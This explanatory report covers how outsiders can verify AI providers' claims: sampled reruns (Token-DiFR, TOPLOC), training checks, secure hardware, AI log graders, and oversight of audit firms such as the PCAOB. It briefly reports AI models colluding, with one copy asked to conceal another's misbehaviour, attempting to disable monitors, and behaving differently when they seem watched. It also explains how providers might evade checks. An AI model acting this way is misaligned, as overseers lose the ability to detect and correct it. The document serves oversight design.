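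The provider has to commit to a fixed version of its records before the verifier draws her sample, for example by publishing a digital fingerprint of the whole log. Otherwise it could alter the outputs she selects so that they pass.

Mismatched models seem to be common. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models. The outputs of 11 did not match the weights (the numbers that define a model) that Meta published. Providers have a motive to substitute a smaller or compressed model, because it costs less to run. But a mismatch can also be an accident. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and made its models insert Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts.

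Reruns by an honest operator don't match exactly either. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding depends on the chip, the software and how many requests the machine is handling. In one experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, 1,000 runs of the same prompt produced 80 different answers, even though the model was set to choose the most likely word every time.

Their method, Token-DiFR, allows for this. The provider and verifier use the same seed for the model's random choices, so only rounding can make an honest provider's output differ. The verifier's copy of the model then picks the same token (a word or part of a word) more than 98% of the time, and when it doesn't, the provider's choice is usually a close second. The differences are larger if the provider has compressed the model to a quarter of its usual precision. With 300 tokens of output, the method gave compressed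 models a more suspicious score than uncompressed ones in over 99.9% of comparisons.

These checks require no extra work from the provider, and the verifier's computer can process a finished answer three to five times as fast as it could write one. Checking 3,000 outputs out of 10 million would take roughly 0.01% of the computing that produced them. The verifier does need a trusted copy of the model and the machines to run it, so the developer of a secret model would have to let her work on its premises. The largest models are expensive even for researchers, and *IMMACULATE* (2026), which tests a similar auditing scheme, leaves out one class of models because the larger versions cost too much to run.

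The accuracy figures are most useful when a provider compresses its model for everyone, because every output then contains evidence of the change. Finding a few altered outputs among many unaltered ones is harder. Suppose the test catches every altered output but wrongly flags 1% of unaltered ones. If 0.1% of outputs are altered, 3,000 checks will produce about 30 false alarms and three real ones, so the verifier needs a second test to tell them apart. Detection is harder still when the provider and verifier use different chips. Under those conditions, Token-DiFR had difficulty detecting a slight increase in the randomness of one model's answers.

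A customer without the seed or the records can only compare general patterns in the answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) finds that such comparisons do poorly at detecting compressed models, and are much less effective if the provider swaps models for a random share of requests. A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

Some methods compare the model's internal calculations instead of its words. In *TOPLOC* (2025), the provider stores a compact record of these calculations with each answer, and the verifier reruns the answer to see whether the calculations match. A related method from Karvonen and colleagues can detect a compressed model from two tokens. But a match shows only that the model could have processed the text. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a provider could write any text, run it through the genuine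 model to produce a matching record, and pass the check. Token-DiFR makes this much harder because the words themselves must agree with the shared seed.

### Rerunning training steps

A verifier can check claims about training in a similar way. Training changes a model's weights in many small steps, each using a batch of data. If the developer records the data and saves the weights at regular intervals, the verifier can pick a random interval, rerun the training from the saved weights on the recorded data, and check whether the result matches the next saved version. This would test a claim that the developer trained the model only on approved data.

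Training is harder to verify than single answers because each step starts from the result of the last, so small rounding differences can grow. The verifier has to allow for these differences, which gives a dishonest developer some room to hide changes. The accuracy figures for Token-DiFR therefore don't apply to training.

A small number of altered steps may also matter more than a small number of altered answers. If a developer altered 0.1% of a million training steps, 3,000 random checks would probably find at least one of them. If it altered only one step, the same checks would have a 0.3% chance of finding it, though the developer might have used that step to insert a hidden instruction. The verifier can reduce the risk by checking that each interval begins with exactly the weights that ended the previous one, which takes little work even for the whole record. She should also check that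 the final weights match those of the model in use, since the developer might have trained it further after the record ended.

### Technical checks on everything

Computers can apply some checks to every output or log. Three approaches have very different costs:

| Check | What it can establish | Cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure hardware | Approved software and weights ran on a particular chip | Probably modest, since the chip runs the ordinary calculation | Flaws in the chip or the approved software, and work done on other machines |
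| Zero-knowledge proof | A stated calculation produced this output | Many minutes for each token | Whether the calculation was safe, and outputs nobody submitted for proof |
| Automated log review | Which logs look suspicious to the reviewing model | At least one extra model run for each log | Misbehaviour the reviewer misses, and events nobody logged |

**Secure hardware** runs a program in a protected part of a chip, and the chip signs a statement identifying the software and weights it has loaded. Engineers also call this statement an attestation, although a machine signs it and the relying party has to trust the chip's manufacturer. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* considers this the most robust protection against swapped models. But to interpret the signed statement, an outsider needs to know which software and weights it should identify. The paper therefore recommends open-source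 software and a reliable way to publish the fingerprints of approved models.

Zero-knowledge proofs let a provider prove that a certain calculation produced an output, without revealing the model's weights or requiring the verifier to trust the chip. But the proofs are slow to produce. Karvonen and colleagues cite one system that took 2,646 seconds (about 44 minutes) to prove a single token from a small model. Another needed 803 seconds for each pass through a somewhat larger model, plus 986 seconds of preparation. At 803 seconds per token, proving a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days. Sampling wouldn't solve this, because proving a random 3,000 such answers one after another would take about 150 years.

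**Automated log review** uses AI to read more logs than people could. Williams and colleagues used AI graders to analyse about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. The review was not universal, because they excluded business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, among others. They warn that graders often depend on the model's written reasoning to spot deception. If future models reason less openly, the graders may miss more deception.

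Reading every session is most useful for rare events, such as the five attempts to disable a monitor among 10 million sessions, which a random sample would almost certainly miss. A grader that reads every session and catches 80% of attempts would find about four of the five. But if it also wrongly flags one honest session in 1,000, those four will be among about 10,000 false alarms. A slower, more careful grader could read the flagged sessions, and people could read those it also flags.

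The graders' mistakes may not be independent, particularly if the grader and the model it checks have the same developer and similar training. A model could also try to influence its reviewer. METR reports that the incidents OpenAI shared about GPT-5.6 Sol included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. An evaluator should therefore have people, or a model from another developer, reread a random sample of the logs that the first grader passed.

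### Whether the test measured safety

Hardware signatures and reruns can confirm that a particular model got a particular score on a test, but the test may be a poor measure of safety. In 2025, before releasing gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI tested whether a malicious user could retrain it to help with biological or cyber attacks. OpenAI asked outsiders to review its method rather than repeat the experiments, because few organisations outside the big AI companies could run them.

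METR, one of the reviewers, read a draft of the method, descriptions of the training data and transcripts from an earlier model. It made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. One concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures. An earlier version of the test had overestimated how well models performed, so OpenAI corrected it and tested the models again. Rerunning the original test on the original model would have reproduced the wrong score, so someone had to examine the questions and the scoring to find the problem.

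METR also asked what results would lead OpenAI to classify a model as highly capable in these areas. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biological and chemical risks, but it did not disclose them or explain how it chose them. An outsider could therefore have confirmed every score and still not known whether the model had passed.

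## Checking many AI attestations and the auditors behind them

Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, so outsiders can audit each of them every year. Thousands of other organisations put AI into products, such as software that screens job applicants or answers patients' questions, and nobody could examine all of these organisations as closely as METR examines a leading developer. An overseer faced with thousands of attestations can instead sample the past work of the firms that sign them.

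### A handful of developers

Auditing only five of ten leading AI developers would save the cost of five audits but leave some of the world's most powerful systems unexamined. With so few developers, an overseer should audit all of them and use sampling within each audit, where the evaluator has to choose among training records, logs and staff.

Sampling an evaluator's past work is also of little use here. If an evaluator signs three attestations a year and one in five of her attestations is wrong, re-audits of all three will find no errors about half the time. The overseer should still re-audit them all, because each one matters so much. Brundage and colleagues suggest having a second auditor with equivalent access repeat the first one's work.

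A second auditor also helps when the first has grown too close to the company. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo warns that evaluators with a desk in the building will go to Friday drinks and find it hard to criticise people who have become their friends. But he thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents, so keeping them out of the building would limit the access they need most.

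### Twenty firms and 2,000 attestations

Suppose 20 audit firms each sign 100 attestations a year that a deployed AI system meets a safety standard. Each year, an oversight body picks six of each firm's attestations at random and has another auditor re-audit those systems. This comes to 120 re-audits a year, or 6% of all the attestations. If the body confirms that any of a firm's six is false, it re-audits the firm's other 94.

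| False attestations among a firm's 100 | Chance of finding at least one in a year (6 re-audits) | Chance over five years (30 re-audits) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98.7% | Over 99% |
| 20 | 75% | Over 99% |
| 5 | 27% | 79% |
| 1 | 6% | 27% |

The programme will almost certainly catch a firm that signs whatever its clients want, but will usually miss one that is merely careless. To have a 95% chance of catching a firm with five false attestations in a hundred, the body would have to re-audit 45 attestations from each firm, or 900 in all.

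If the re-auditor recognises only 70% of false attestations, roughly the share that the first auditors recognised in the diet-drug settlement, the chance of catching the worst firm falls from 98.7% to about 93%. The re-auditor also needs the version of the system that the firm tested, so the body should require firms to keep the test records and either keep a fixed copy of the model or have guaranteed access to one.

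Fully reviewing a firm after a single failure can add many audits. If all 20 firms had a failure rate of 5%, about five of them would trigger a full review each year, adding roughly 500 re-audits to the original 120. The body could instead re-audit 20 more of a firm's attestations after one failure and the rest only after a second. A firm with 50 false attestations would almost certainly fail this second check, and a firm with five would fail it about 62% of the time.

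### Pooling results

The body can learn more from the same number of re-audits by combining several years of results. Over five years, a firm with a 5% failure rate has a 79% chance of at least one failure among its 30 re-audits. But a good firm with a 1% rate has a 27% chance, so one failure in five years is weak evidence that a firm is careless. If the body waits for two failures, it will wrongly suspect the good firm only 3% of the time, but it will catch the careless one only 45% of the time, and the careless firm will have signed 25 false attestations by the end of the five years.

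A running tally avoids some of the delay because the body can act as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Under the sequential test that suited the injury fund, two failures among a firm's first seven re-audits would trigger a full review. But clearing a firm would require 73 clean results, which would take more than twelve years at six re-audits a year.

Pooling results across firms is faster. If 5% of all 2,000 attestations are false, the 120 re-audits should include about six failures, enough to estimate the overall rate to within about four percentage points in a single year. A government could use that estimate to decide whether to trust the system as a whole, but not which firms to distrust. A terrible firm could also go unnoticed among 19 good ones, so the body should keep separate records for each firm as well. As a middle option, it can pool results from firms that have something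 in common, such as the same testing software.

### How the PCAOB inspects accounting firms

American financial auditing has used a similar programme for two decades. According to PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures*, the board annually inspects accounting firms that audit more than 100 public companies, and inspects most others at least once every three years. Inspectors choose some of a firm's completed audits, read the firm's papers on selected parts of each and interview the staff. They send the firm written comments on possible deficiencies and consider its reply before the board decides what to publish.

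Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the share of inspected audits in which each of the six largest firms had too little evidence for its opinion:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Audits inspected in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% | 64 |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% | 64 |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% | 64 |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% | 64 |
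| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% | 29 |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% | 27 |

The rate is higher for audits of brokerage firms. Inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they selected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

Like KPMG's rate, the other firms' rates come mostly from audits picked by risk, so they are not estimates for all of a firm's work. Even if BDO's 29 audits had been a random sample, the margin of error would be about 17 percentage points. The published rates also include only the findings that remained after the firm's objections. CLS Blue Sky Blog explains that a firm can dispute a draft report with the board and then ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, to review the final one. Both stages are confidential.

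James Doty, then chairman of the PCAOB, asked in 2015 whether selecting some audits at random would allow better inferences about how widespread deficiencies are (Whitehouse, 2015). If the board drew 12 audits at random from each of the Big Four, as it did from KPMG in 2025, and found all 48 sound, it could be 95% confident that the average deficiency rate at those firms was below about 6%. An AI oversight body could avoid the PCAOB's difficulty by publishing its random and risk-based results separately from the start.

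### BF Borgers

Inspectors can find a bad attester without anyone stopping it quickly, as happened with BF Borgers, a small accounting firm in Colorado. PCAOB's *2021 Inspection B F Borgers CPA PC* (2022) reports that eight of the nine audits inspectors reviewed in 2019 were deficient, as were all ten in 2021. Between those inspections, the firm's public-company clients grew from 80 to 168. Accounting Today's *SEC shuts down auditor BF Borgers* reports that inspectors then cited all 11 audits they reviewed in 2022.

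Inspectors had picked the audits by risk, so a high deficiency rate was to be expected. But even if 60% of audits picked this way were deficient at an ordinary small firm, the chance that at least 18 of the first 19 would be deficient is about one in 1,200. According to the PCAOB report, the board may review all of a firm's audits in certain situations, and this looks like a good case for doing so.

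The firm kept working until May 2024, when the SEC permanently suspended it. SEC (2024) found that staff had copied papers from earlier audits, changed the dates and recorded planning meetings that never took place. Over two and a half years, 369 clients had used the firm's work in their public filings, and at least 75% of those filings relied on work that broke the rules. The firm and its owner agreed to pay $14 million without admitting or denying the findings.

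More than 170 public companies then had to find a new accountant, according to NZ Herald. Under the SEC's *Staff Statement on Issuer Disclosure and Reporting Obligations* (2024), another accountant had to audit every financial year shown in their next annual reports, including years Borgers had already covered. Companies did not automatically have to amend their old filings. The SEC later gave some of them more time to file, as Newsfile's *SEC Issues Exemptive Order Providing Additional Time for Certain Registrants* (2024) reports.

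An AI oversight body would need a similar plan for the clients of a firm it suspends. In the programme with 20 firms, the other 19 could each take on five or six of the suspended firm's clients. If one firm had signed half of all attestations, the others could not replace it quickly, and the body would be tempted not to suspend it.

Another warning was the owner's workload. NZ Herald reports that Ben Borgers signed more than 140 audit opinions in a year, or more than one every two working days. An oversight body can count every auditor's signatures with almost no effort. It should also have re-auditors repeat some of the tests, because a firm can fabricate convincing audit papers.

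### Near-identical security reports

A 2026 dispute concerns attestations closer to AI safety. Software companies often show customers a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on how the company protects data. In March, an anonymous group accused Delve, a start-up that automates the preparation of these reports, of faking compliance. DeepDelver (2026) alleges in *Delve* that the company produced false evidence and wrote conclusions that auditors simply approved. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the group claimed that 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports it examined were nearly identical.

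Delve denies the accusations. It says that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions and that the supposedly pre-filled evidence consisted of standard templates, according to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). The allegations are unproven, and similar wording alone is weak evidence because honest auditors also use templates.

A computer can easily compare the text of every report, but this can only identify reports that deserve a closer look. To settle the matter, an auditor could pick a few clients at random and check whether the security measures in their reports existed on the dates given. The same two steps would suit AI attestations, many of which will probably describe similar systems in similar words.

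### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues want governments to set up a non-profit body for AI, modelled on the PCAOB. It would set standards for audit firms, inspect their work, fine them for serious violations and withdraw their accreditation. Governments would have final approval of its standards, but it could pay staff more than a government does and change its methods faster than a ministry. Until such a body exists, they want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public reports on the quality of audits. One measure would be how often auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence.

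The PCAOB's recent history suggests that such a body also needs protection from the government that oversees it. CLS Blue Sky Blog reports that the SEC under President Trump replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget. The board's disciplinary actions fell from 51 to 37 in 2025 and its fines fell by half, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). Fewer cases could mean that auditors are behaving better. EY attributes its own improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, but outsiders can't easily test that explanation while the inspection process stays secret.

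Brundage and colleagues propose that the body have varied sources of funding and many board members from outside the AI and auditing industries, and that several governments have the power to appoint and remove members. This would make it harder for one government to weaken the body, but it could also make it harder for governments to agree on strict rules.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A related proposal relies more on competition. Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, wants governments to set safety goals and license private verification organisations. Developers could volunteer for certification by one of them in return for partial protection from lawsuits. Gillian Hadfield, an academic, and Jack Clark of Anthropic have described a similar system. Supporters expect the verifiers to compete to develop better tests.

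Keller Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, objects that verifiers would compete on speed and cost. A developer wants a certificate quickly and cheaply, so a verifier that does more than the rules require will lose business. He compares verifiers with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Those agencies were also licensed, but banks paid them to rate packages of loans and could go to another agency if they disliked a rating.

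Freedman's proposal would let a government withdraw the licence of a verifier that failed to meet its safety goals. Scholl doubts that such threats work, because the harm may appear a decade after the verifier has collected its fees, and governments hesitate to destroy large firms in a concentrated market. Re-audits partly solve the problem of delay, because they can expose a bad attestation within months, before anyone is hurt, but they don't address governments' reluctance to act. BF Borgers grew while inspectors kept finding fault with it, which is consistent with Scholl's view, though clients may have chosen the firm for its price without knowing how bad its work was.

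Other supporters of outside audits agree that much of the problem is real and want to change who pays the auditors. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose that the leading companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. A contribution of 0.05% of spending on AI infrastructure and other capital would have been $10 million to $50 million per company. The plan would also rotate assessors after a set period. Brundage and colleagues favour standard contract terms that prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor.

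Scholl acknowledges that random assignment of verifiers was part of the solution discussed for rating agencies, but argues that it would remove the competition that Fathom's proposal depends on. That is true if assignment is purely random and firms get equal shares, but an oversight body could give more assignments to firms whose attestations hold up better in re-audits, while still choosing at random which firm audits which developer. Firms would then compete on accuracy, as the audit firms in Gujarat did once their pay depended on it. Six re-audits a year are too few to rank competent firms, so the body would have to combine several years of results or plant systems with known faults.

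### Too few evaluators

All of these proposals need people who can do the work. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the team that built the system. Koivula and Tlaie describe many assessors as small organisations that risk depending on the companies they evaluate. They also describe philanthropic funding as unpredictable and too scarce to support a larger industry. Brundage and colleagues call for reports at least every quarter on how many audits existing organisations could carry out, which suggests that nobody had a reliable count in January 2026.

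If each audit takes two people 20 working days, the 2,000 original audits would occupy roughly 360 people full-time for a year, and the 120 re-audits would occupy about 22. At $200,000 a year for each person, the re-audits would cost $4.4 million, or $2,200 per attestation, which is cheap compared with the original audits. But a full review of one bad firm's other 94 attestations would occupy another 17 people for a year, so the oversight body needs staff in reserve or the right to borrow them from other firms.

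Auditing every product as thoroughly as leading developers are audited would not be feasible. Apollo assigned six people to OpenAI for four months to assess four claims. The same effort for each of 2,000 systems would take about 4,000 people working for a year.

Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers, who already have many of the skills, to work on audits part-time. They also warn that small audit firms may refuse to examine the riskiest systems for fear of lawsuits they could not afford. Limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice would help, as long as victims still have someone to sue.

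### When every auditor uses the same test

The programme catches firms whose work is worse than the re-auditor's, but it cannot detect a mistake that the firms and re-auditors all make. Suppose all 20 firms use the same popular test, and 200 of the 2,000 systems have a dangerous fault that it misses. The firms will pass all 200. If the re-auditors run the same test, they will agree, and re-auditing all 2,000 systems would be as falsely reassuring as re-auditing 120.

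The results would even look like a success, because auditors who share a test agree. The measure of agreement that Brundage and colleagues recommend can expose careless auditors but not a bad test. The oversight body should have some re-auditors use a method that the firms don't. If 20 of the 120 re-audits used a method that reliably detected the fault, those 20 would have about an 88% chance of finding at least one affected system.

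Auditing firms' tests can share a flaw even if no firm makes a mistake. Krywko reports that researchers at Transluce gave models identical tasks but varied the apparent identity of the user. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI company. The differences were small on average, but if models also behave better with auditors, every firm's tests could be wrong in the same direction. Chiodo proposes sampling what models do when they don't seem to have detected that anyone is watching. Transluce's head, Jacob Steinhardt, replies that reading random conversations doesn't help anyone anticipate new problems. Both are probably right, since records of real use can show that a test is misleading but contain only what has already happened.

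### When one miss is a catastrophe

Re-auditing six attestations in a hundred makes sense only if the oversight body can tolerate missing some false ones, as it usually can for hiring tools. But suppose one of the 2,000 systems could cause $10 billion of damage if its attestation were false. The programme has a 94% chance of not re-auditing that system that year. A re-audit costs about $36,000, so Deming's rule favours checking such a system whenever the chance of a preventable disaster is above roughly one in 275,000.

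Deterrence is also weak in such cases, because no audit firm could pay for the damage. BF Borgers and its owner paid $14 million, about 0.1% of $10 billion in damage. The oversight body should therefore re-audit all of the most dangerous systems, not just a sample, before anyone uses them, with a different method from the first audit. If each audit misses one fault in ten and their mistakes are independent, both will miss one in a hundred. That may still be too many for a system that could kill thousands of people, and the developer would need safeguards that work even when both auditors are wrong.
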